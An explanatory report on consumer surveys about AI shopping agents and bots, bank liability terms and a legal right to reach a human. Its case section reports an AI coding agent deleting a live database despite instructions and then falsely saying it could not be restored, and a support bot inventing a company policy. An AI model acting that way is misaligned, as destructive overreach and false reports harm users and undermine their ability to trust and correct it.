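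Most sponsors have a commercial interest in the results. Croud, Adyen and Accenture benefit if shops think customers are ready for agents, while fraud-prevention companies benefit from worry. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that one fraud-prevention company, SEON, surveyed 2,026 US adults and found that 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card even for a purchase they had requested. A sponsor can promote its interests without being dishonest by choosing which true number to put in the headline. Croud's report, for example, also contains the much lower figures for each category.

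The best evidence on US adults is probably the Consumer Reports survey, because Consumer Reports doesn't sell agents and its panel was recruited from randomly selected households instead of people who sign up for online surveys. The survey's figure of about 24% for routine purchases is close to Croud's results for single categories. It may be a little low, because the question came after many others about errors, bias and misuse of data. The question also described an agent that decided for itself to buy something when it noticed supplies were running low, and people generally like unrequested actions less.

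### Willingness falls when money moves

The surveys agree much more on the order in which people would hand over tasks. In PYMNTS Intelligence's survey, 56% of respondents would let an agent search for and compare products, 44% would let it start a purchase for them to approve, and 35% would give it access to their saved payment details. In Accenture's, 74% would give an agent specific tasks such as organising a return, 32% would let it choose a product, and 9% would let it buy one on its own. *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (Sandle, 2026) reports that most people in Europe also accept advice but aren't ready to give an agent control of their money.

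PYMNTS Intelligence also reports that 6% would give agents full autonomy, but the matching question was about which payment method to use for a $300 purchase. Someone might let an agent buy a television and still want to choose the card, so this figure shouldn't be used as a measure of willingness to let an agent buy.

Willingness to delegate rises again after the purchase. In the PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 46% would let an agent start a return. Accenture found people most open to independent agents for negotiating and for dealing with problems after a purchase. In EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?*, a survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 countries, 34% would prefer an AI assistant that contacts customer service and fixes problems without involving them.

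People's comfort with AI acting alone depends on what it does. In the Consumer Reports survey, 62% were comfortable with AI that flags possible fraud and freezes the account if necessary. Freezing an account without asking is a drastic step, but it protects the customer's money and the bank can reverse it. Only 32% were comfortable with an agent moving money between their own accounts to avoid fees, and 74% were uncomfortable with one applying for a loan or credit card when it decided they might need more credit.

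Some caution about purchases is sensible. Wahba describes a test in which Visa sent 22 personal AI agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended with a suitable purchase or suggestion. Shoppers who want to see the product an agent has chosen before paying for it may therefore trust the agent about as much as they should.

Using chatbots doesn't seem to make people much more comfortable with AI in financial matters. According to Consumer Reports, 47% of people who had recently used an AI chatbot or similar tool were very comfortable with AI giving them driving directions, compared with 25% of others. The shares were 6% and 4% for an algorithm that sets insurance premiums from their driving data. But the chatbot users had mostly used AI that answers questions, and a few months with an agent that buys things could have a different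 effect.

Opinions about AI in general are an even worse guide. Gallup (2026) found that negative views had grown especially among young adults, and 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 now think AI does more harm than good. Yet in SEON's survey, Generation Z were less likely than baby boomers to be uncomfortable with an agent using their card (47% compared with 65%). Young people may worry about what AI will do to society and still find it convenient for shopping.

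### The conditions people name

Consumer Reports and PYMNTS Intelligence both gave people a list of safeguards and asked which would make them more comfortable with agents acting for them:

| Safeguard | Consumer Reports | PYMNTS Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A human who can stop the agent or help if something goes wrong | 47% | 40% |
| Approval before each action or purchase | 45% | 37% |
| Full reimbursement, or clear liability, for mistakes | 44% | 28% |
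| An easy way to undo or cancel | 43% | 33% |
| Protection of personal data, or control over its use | 36% | 34% |
| Spending limits | Not listed | 28% |
| Regulation by a government agency | 23% | Not listed |

The wording differs between the two lists, which may explain the gap on reimbursement. A promise to repay everything is more attractive than clarity about who is liable, since the customer might be the one liable.

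In the Consumer Reports survey, the top four safeguards are too close to rank confidently, but they differ greatly in how much work they require from the user. Approving every purchase takes time and removes much of the benefit of delegating, while a guarantee of reimbursement takes no time unless something goes wrong. If the two reassure about as many people, companies that want customers to delegate more should probably offer the guarantee. The survey can't confirm this, because respondents guessed what would make them more comfortable, not how much they would then delegate.

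Spending limits alone don't seem to be enough, since Forrester's respondents were mostly uncomfortable even with them. In both the Consumer Reports and PYMNTS Intelligence surveys, about a quarter of people said nothing on the list would make them comfortable. The PYMNTS Intelligence figure ranged from 9% in the United Arab Emirates to 31% in the United States.

Access to a human looks far more important when people are asked about it directly. The logistics company Radial reports that 42% of people expect to be able to speak with a human if issues arise. CXM's *Consumers Will Let AI Shop for Them, Just Don’t Touch the Card* (2026), an article about the same research, says that 77% would use AI tools only if they could still reach a human representative. Gartner (2026) found that 87% of customers call this option essential when companies use generative AI for service. Most people will agree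 that a sensible safeguard is essential, but they select only some of the safeguards on a long list. The lower figures are a better guide to how access to a human compares with other safeguards, and the higher ones to how many people would object if a company removed it.

In a Consumer Reports survey, only 6% of people said the customer should be most responsible if an agent made a harmful financial decision without the customer's specific approval. A third chose the financial company that provided the agent, and 6% chose the technology company that built it. A quarter chose one of those two companies, depending on which was at fault, and 14% thought it could be either company or the customer.

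Forrester's respondents expected the AI platform to take responsibility for a mistaken purchase. The two results are consistent if people blame whoever gave them the agent, which was an AI company in Forrester's survey and a bank in the other. Both expectations are hard to reconcile with banks telling customers to bear their own losses. People might accept more of the blame for a purchase they had approved, but the Consumer Reports question excluded such purchases.

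### How much bad service people put up with

In a Gartner survey of 3,566 business and private customers in February and March 2026, only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Gartner doesn't report how many would ring a call centre again after a bad call. It also doesn't say in its announcement whether the respondents had had a bad experience with a chatbot or only imagined one. Someone who needs a refund may well try the chatbot again if it is the only quick way to get one.

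In the same survey, 50% said companies' use of generative AI made service easier. Among customers who used generative AI, 58% had let it complete a task for them, such as booking an appointment or placing an order. Gartner asked people unwilling to deal with AI what might change their minds, and they most often named the ability to switch to a human. This fits the experiments in which customers avoided bots largely because of what happens when the bot fails.

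Qualtrics, which sells software for managing customer experience, surveyed more than 20,000 people in 14 countries in the third quarter of 2025. It asked which tasks they had recently used AI for and what benefits they got (Qualtrics XM Institute, *Consumer sentiment toward AI evolves, 2026*, 2026). Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports that nearly one in five users of AI customer service saw no benefit. According to Qualtrics' *2026 Consumer Experience Trends Report*, this was 13 percentage points above the average for AI tasks, so the average must have been about 5%.

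The comparison is with other uses of AI, not with human staff. People choose most of those other uses and can give up the ones that don't help, but they often use a company's bot because the company directs them to it. They also contact customer service when something has already gone wrong, and may report no benefit from a bot that correctly refuses a refund. "Fails" is therefore too strong, especially since more than four in five users reported some benefit. The result is still useful evidence that people get less from customer service bots they didn't choose than from AI they chose to use.

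Consumer Reports found a more even split among Americans who had encountered a financial company's customer service chatbot: 36% felt positive about the experience, 42% felt negative and 22% had no opinion. Only 35% were comfortable with a chatbot that could access their account and fix a billing problem.

Opinions of AI customer support may be improving. Lorikeet (2026), which sells AI for customer support, surveyed people in the United States, Britain and Canada in July 2026. Nearly twice as many said their opinion of AI support had improved over the past year as said it had worsened. Lorikeet recruited them through Prolific, and people who take paid online studies may be unusually patient with software. Opinions can also improve and still be poor. Gallup, however, found that Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had declined. Both trends could be real if chatbots are getting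 better at solving problems while people grow more suspicious of the companies that use them.

### Being open to it and doing it

Radial found that 58% of people were open to placing an order through an AI assistant, but only 6% had done so. It commissioned two surveys of 1,000 US consumers each, in December 2025 and January 2026. When asked how much freedom they would give an agent, 34% would let it act only if they approved each action, 23% wanted only suggestions and 21% didn't want it to act for them at all. The remaining 22% might allow more. So many of the 58% are probably open to using an assistant only if it asks first.

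The gap between 58% and 6% is partly due to limited availability. In January 2026, few shops sold through ChatGPT, and Meta had not yet launched Muse. People can also be open to something without planning to do it.

Gartner's survey of service customers found a similar gap. Of those surveyed, 49% were open to dealing with a chatbot, had the company offered it, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest contact with a company. Gartner attributes the gap to bad past experiences. But the 7% is a share of all customers, including those whose company had no chatbot, so we can't tell from these figures how many people turned down a chatbot they had said they would use.

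Customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, as the company's own chatbot. This is some of the better evidence that people prefer AI they choose themselves, though an outside tool can usually only give advice, so they still have to go to the company for a refund. But in Accenture's survey, people were more than twice as likely to trust a shopping agent run by a brand or retailer as one run by an AI company. In practice, agents from AI companies such as Meta and xAI placed most of the agent orders Forter recorded in late November.

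People's reports of what they have already done aren't always reliable. In EY's survey, 16% of people said they had used AI that acts on their behalf in the previous six months, but the definition was broad enough to include self-driving taxis. EY also found that 11% said they had let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks without intervention. In the Consumer Reports survey, only 1% of Americans said they had used a financial service in which AI made decisions or took actions without following fixed rules, and 29% weren't sure whether they had.

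EY's survey covered many more countries, which may explain part of the difference. But Consumer Reports also asked the 1% what they had used, and most described ordinary automation such as overdraft protection, scheduled transfers and fraud alerts. Without that follow-up question, Consumer Reports would have counted them all as users of AI agents. SEON's respondents may have applied the term just as loosely, since 68% said they used an AI agent every week for a personal task.

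Predictions call for even more caution. In the PYMNTS Intelligence survey, 64% expected to use AI shopping agents at least occasionally within two years. Forrester offers Apple Pay as a comparison. Although Apple Pay is fast and secure, it took more than a decade for one in four US online adults to report having used it for a purchase in the past three months. An agent could save people much more time than Apple Pay, which mostly replaces taking out a card, but it might also choose what they buy, which Apple Pay doesn't do.

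## Case reports: failures, reversals and who pays for mistakes

Many people in the surveys wanted to be able to reach a human, and many wanted someone else to pay for an agent's mistakes. Individual cases show how these mistakes occur and what happens to the people affected.

### Klarna brings people back

Klarna is a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. In early 2024 it gave much of its customer service to an AI assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. The trade publication CX Dive reported that the assistant handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two thirds of the total, and resolved them in under two minutes on average. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 people.

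If 700 people had shared the 2.3 million chats, each would have handled about 3,300 in a month, or one every three minutes of the working day. This is possible because staff can handle several chats at once, but it suggests that many of the chats were short and simple. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents and soon passed him on to a person. It didn't make anything up, but he thought it was basically a filter in front of customer support.

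In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) also quotes his promise to customers that "there will be always a human if you want". Klarna began recruiting service workers who could choose their own hours and work from home.

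The new scheme had only two workers when many people took it as the end of Klarna's experiment with AI. Klarna had changed its promise about customers' access to people, but the assistant still handled two thirds of inquiries, the same share as in its first month. One aim of the scheme was to replace some of the thousands of service workers Klarna already employed through outside firms. The company still didn't replace most employees who left, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that it was "very much still AI-first".

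It is hard to tell how far quality had fallen. Klarna claimed in its earnings report for the first quarter of 2025 that there had been "no drop in consumer satisfaction" since it introduced the assistant, and by the third quarter it rated satisfaction with the assistant as "on-par" with that for human staff. The analyst Kate Leggett told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle complicated questions. These accounts could both be true, since average satisfaction can stay level when most questions are easy, even if customers with hard ones fare worse. If the assistant gets the easier questions, equal ratings may mean that it does worse than staff would on the same questions. Klarna also had a reason to sound confident, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

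In November 2025, Klarna said its assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, the staffing figure was still above 850 in early 2026. The rise from 700 to 853 may only reflect Klarna's growing number of customers. The staffing figure measures how much work the assistant took on, which could include chats that ended because the customer gave up.

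Klarna (2026) reported that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 27% higher than a year earlier, so poor service has evidently not driven away large numbers of customers. But shoppers usually choose Klarna at the checkout for its payment terms and use the assistant only later, if something goes wrong.

Siemiatkowski's promise that customers can reach a person may also be changing. Sacra reports that in mid-2025 he talked of using people for "VIP service" while AI dealt with the easy questions. Klarna sells paid memberships, and if only some customers could reach a person quickly, the safeguard would be much weaker than the one he promised in May.

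### Three failures of different kinds

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it still needed the 45 roles, and let the workers choose between staying, moving to another job and leaving.

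The staff noticed the problem first because they were answering the calls. After a few weeks, the bank cancelled the redundancies fairly easily and went on using AI, but it couldn't give customers back the time they had spent waiting. Most of them had little choice except to keep ringing. The bot may still have been useful, since a bot can answer some calls while the total rises for other reasons.

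In April 2025 an AI support bot at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, invented a company policy. Some programmers found that Cursor logged them out whenever they switched computers. When one of them emailed support, the bot, under the name "Sam", replied that this was expected under a new policy of one device per subscription. Other users read about the answer on Reddit, and several announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then explained that a change to login security had probably caused the logouts. The company refunded the first user and said it would label AI replies in support emails.

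Truell could correct the false statement in a few sentences, but he couldn't make people resubscribe. The answer was so harmful because it was plausible. It explained a fault as a deliberate decision, so a customer who believed it had no reason to report the fault again. Taobao's count of repeat contacts would not have included such a customer.

In the third case, the user had chosen the agent himself. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. On the ninth day the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

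If Lemkin had believed the agent's false report, it could have harmed him more than the deletion did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin kept building software with Replit. One user's decision to stay proves very little, but it fits the idea that people will forgive a serious mistake if the agent is useful enough and they get their data back.

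Lemkin also had a large audience and the attention of Replit's chief executive. The Australian bank's staff had a union, and Cursor's customers supported one another. People without such help probably get slower and worse remedies, and reporters are less likely to hear about their cases.

News coverage is therefore a poor guide to how often agents fail. If one in 100,000 of Klarna's chats in that first month had gone badly wrong, 23 customers could have complained to a journalist, even though the assistant was extremely reliable. A small shop's bot that wrongly refused one in ten refunds might never appear in the news, because most of the customers it refused would give up.

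### An assistant that people keep using

Erica, Bank of America's virtual assistant, has been in the bank's app since 2018. Customers use it for everyday tasks such as checking balances, tracking spending and spotting unusual transactions, according to Banking Exchange's *AI tools drive 30bn digital interactions at Bank of America*. EMARKETER's *Bank of America’s digital prowess keeps growing* reports, from the bank's data, that 20.6 million customers used Erica nearly 700 million times in 2025, or about 34 times each on average.

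Bank of America now counts 3.8 billion interactions with Erica since its launch and nearly 200 million a quarter, up from an average of about 175 million a quarter in 2025. The bank has an interest in reporting high numbers because they help present it as a leader in technology. It may also count tips that Erica sends unprompted, in which case customers started fewer interactions than the totals suggest. The title of the Banking Exchange article credits AI tools with driving 30 billion digital interactions, but Erica's 700 million in 2025 would be only about 2% of them.

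Even so, few customer-facing AI systems have such a long record of repeated use. Customers didn't choose Erica as they might choose a personal agent, but they can avoid it by using the app's menus, phoning the bank or visiting a branch. Their repeated use of it is therefore better evidence of acceptance than the use of a bot that customers must get past to request a refund. General questions about AI in customer service can mislead because they don't separate these uses. Morine's *Can AI Customer Service Actually Replace Humans?* reports a 2025 survey in which 53% of shoppers said they disliked or hated AI customer service, but someone who hates arguing with a bot about a refund may be happy to ask one for her balance.

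Erica's success is much weaker evidence about delegation, because most of these everyday tasks involve giving information, and a customer can check a balance in seconds. For harder conversations, the bank uses AI to assist its staff. More than 18,000 service workers use EricaAssist, which summarises calls and finds relevant guidance as they talk. Bank of America (2026) says the tool shortens calls by nearly a minute on average. Like the drafting tools in the Alibaba trials, it leaves a person responsible for the answer.

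### Air Canada pays for its chatbot's mistake

Lemkin got his data back and Cursor's customer got a refund because the companies agreed to help. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, is the best-known ruling on what happens when a company refuses.

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a traveller could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but it linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets between Vancouver and Toronto, applied for the reduced fare and kept a screenshot of the chat. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot's answer was misleading but refused the refund, and at one point offered a C$200 coupon.

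The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims. Moffatt had to show negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. It made an untrue or misleading statement.
3. It was careless in making the statement.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it.
5. The customer lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have followed the link. The tribunal replied that customers have no reason to think one part of a company's website is more accurate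 than another.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Ivanova writes that Air Canada had to give back $880, but that was roughly the refund Moffatt had asked for.

The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. But it applied an ordinary rule about careless statements, and courts in other countries with similar law would probably do the same. Someone who bought a second Cursor subscription because of Sam's invented policy, for example, might have a similar claim.

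The ruling gives companies only a weak incentive to fix their bots. Moffatt waited well over a year for about C$800, and few people would go to the trouble. If a bot's wrong answer cost 1,000 customers $650 each, and ten of them claimed and won, the company would pay back $6,500 of the $650,000 they lost.

### Whose mistake is it when a customer's own agent errs?

Moffatt had only believed what the airline told him. A customer who gives her own agent access to her bank account is in a weaker position, because US law protects her mainly against transfers she didn't authorise. *AI in banking*, a page from the banking software company Backbase, explains that Regulation E limits her loss to $50 if she reports an unauthorised transfer within two days, and that the limit rises the longer she waits. If she gives a friend her card to buy a sandwich and he buys a Tesla, the bank doesn't have to repay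 her. Under the regulation's official commentary, a customer is similarly liable for transfers by someone who exceeds the authority she gave them, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

In November 2026 Citi applied this reasoning to AI in a new section of its online user agreement (Citi, 2026). The section cautions customers against using other companies' agents in its online or mobile banking. If they do, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised. Customers are responsible if the agent misunderstands them, does something unintended or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". They also have to monitor the agent. If the login details they gave the agent leak, Citi treats whatever anyone does with them as authorised too. The section doesn't apply to Citi's own AI tools.

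The rule on misunderstandings is close to the existing rule about the friend with the card, but the rule on leaks goes much further, because the customer never chose to give a thief access. The federal law behind Regulation E bars contracts from waiving the rights it grants, so a court might refuse to enforce Citi's rule against a customer whose agent was hacked. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is already examining whether major banks are shifting these losses unfairly.

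Other banks have made related changes:

| Bank | Position on other companies' agents |
|---|---|
| Citi | Doesn't allow them to log in, and treats what they do as authorised by the customer |
| Wells Fargo | May treat their requests as the customer's own, and may block them |
| JPMorgan Chase | Said it would block them from customers' accounts |
| Bank of America | Limits their access until it has rules on who is liable for payments |

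The Wells Fargo terms took effect on 24 November and appear in the bank's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). Albu (2026) reports the access restrictions at the other three banks in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that PNC and Citizens have also changed their terms.

Banks need a rule for what happens when an AI agent gets into a customer's account, because they can't keep every agent out. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October that banks had already found customers' personal agents working inside accounts. An agent with the right password can look much like the customer to a bank.

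Banks have a reasonable argument for refusing to pay. They didn't choose the agent and can't see what the customer asked it to do. If they had to repay every transfer that a customer blamed on a misunderstanding, some customers would be careless and a few would lie. But a customer who must watch everything her agent does loses much of the time she hoped to save, and she can't fix its software or protect it against hackers.

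The banks also have a financial motive. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest, which would benefit many customers but cost their banks money. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud* (Revell, 2026) reports that a group of banks warned in September that shopping by AI agents could outpace consumer protections. Two months later, Citi's new terms left its customers with more of the risk.

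Mistaken transfers can also be hard to reverse. Under Bank of America's *Online Banking Service Agreement* (2026), a customer can send another customer up to $3,500 a day using the recipient's account number. Nobody can cancel an immediate transfer once it has gone through, but the sender can cancel a scheduled one until the night before its date. An agent that scheduled every payment for the next day would give its owner until that night to catch mistakes, though payments would arrive later.

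If the bank refuses to help, her options may be limited. The agreement includes an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker, and a ban on class actions. In NCLC's *Bank of America Adoption of Forced Arbitration Provisions* (2026), consumer groups protested to the bank in May that the change would block customers' access to the courts. For small losses, the ban on class actions may matter more. A thousand customers who each lost $300 could share a lawyer in a class action, but hardly any would pay for one alone.

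### What payment companies cover

Citi's new section covers agents that use its online or mobile banking. A shopper whose agent pays by card on a shop's website is generally better protected. US law limits her liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, and Backbase notes that Visa and Mastercard came to offer zero liability as standard. She can also dispute a charge if the goods never arrive or aren't as described.

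None of this covers a perfectly good television that the agent shouldn't have bought. Meta's no-fee returns on purchases through Link come closer, since they may let the owner send back a bad choice, but they can't help with a concert ticket after the concert. In practice, the customer's prospects depend on what kind of mistake it was:

| What went wrong | Main way to recover the loss | Who probably pays if the claim fails |
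|---|---|---|
| A company's bot promised a refund that didn't exist | Complaint or small claim against the company | Customer |
| The agent bought a television that arrived broken | Return, wallet protection or card dispute | Customer |
| The agent bought the wrong television | Return, if the shop or wallet allows it | Customer |
| The agent sent money to the wrong person | Asking the recipient to return it | Customer |
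| A thief used login details leaked by the agent | Claim under Regulation E, which the bank may contest | Customer |

The last column is the same in every row because the customer has usually paid by the time she discovers the mistake, and has to persuade someone to give the money back. She is most likely to succeed with the broken television and least likely with the money sent to the wrong person.

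Payment companies are trying to make agents' purchases easier to recognise. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents make card payments, and that the trading company Robinhood launched a credit card for agents in May 2026. Mastercard gives each approved agent a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent. The bank can then see that an agent made the payment, and a stolen token is less useful than a stolen card.

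American Banker describes two open questions: how a bank can confirm that an agent has permission to act, and who absorbs the loss when the agent makes a mistake. Tokens help with the first but might make the second harder for customers, because a clear record that the customer approved the agent is also good evidence that she authorised the payment. She would be better protected if the record included her instructions, so that she could prove she had asked for something else.

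Makers of financial software can disclaim responsibility as banks do. Under the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask's terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, users who give an agent their credentials remain "fully responsible" for what it does. Cryptocurrency payments generally can't be reversed, so these users have less protection than almost anyone with a bank account.

In Moffatt's case and in the banks' terms, the loss falls on whoever put the agent to work. That seems fair for Air Canada, which could test its chatbot and decide what it was allowed to promise, but less fair for a private person using a product she can't inspect. The agent's developer could prevent the same mistake for millions of users at once, and many people in the surveys expected the company that provided an agent to pay for its mistakes. Making developers liable for at least the losses from hacking would give them a stronger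 reason to prevent it, though they would raise prices to cover some of the cost or refuse to let agents handle money.

### A right to reach a person

Customers stuck with a company's bot often need to reach a person before they need to go to court. Klarna promises access to a person but can withdraw that promise, whereas Spain has made access a legal right. Spain's customer service law (Law 10/2025) took effect on 28 December 2025, and companies have until the end of December 2026 to comply. It applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy, water, telephone and banking. These companies may not rely solely on bots or recorded messages, and a customer who phones can ask for a person. Companies have to answer 95% of such calls within three minutes on average and generally resolve complaints within 15 working days.

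The European Union has a narrower rule for financial services sold at a distance, such as loans and insurance bought online. Since 19 June 2026, customers who get explanations from a chatbot or similar tool before signing a contract have had the right to ask for a person.

The United States has proposals but no general right of this kind. In August 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, announced plans for a rule that would make banks and other financial companies let customers reach a person by pressing a single button. It had not proposed the rule when the administration changed in January 2025. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which two senators introduced in July 2025, would require companies to disclose their use of AI in customer service and to transfer customers to a person in the United States on request. The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless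 both houses pass it first.

Terra Higginson, an analyst quoted by Morine, argues that when the rules don't allow a refund, a bot can settle the matter as a judge would and spare staff from being shouted at. Protecting staff is a good reason to use a bot for some refusals. But a judge doesn't work for one of the parties, and customers can usually appeal a judge's decision. Air Canada's chatbot got the airline's own rules wrong, and the customer who was 55 short at Taobao got the money only because a person checked the agent's answer.

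Spain's time limits address the queue, which the experiments suggest is a large part of what people dislike about bots, but customers also need to reach someone with the authority to correct a mistake, rather than someone who can only repeat the refusal. From 2027, Spanish companies could record how many customers ask for a person after trying a bot, and how often that person changes the outcome. If staff overturn one refusal in five, the bot is turning away many people with valid claims. If they overturn one in 500, most customers who ask for a person will wait longer for the same answer, though some may still prefer to hear it from a human.
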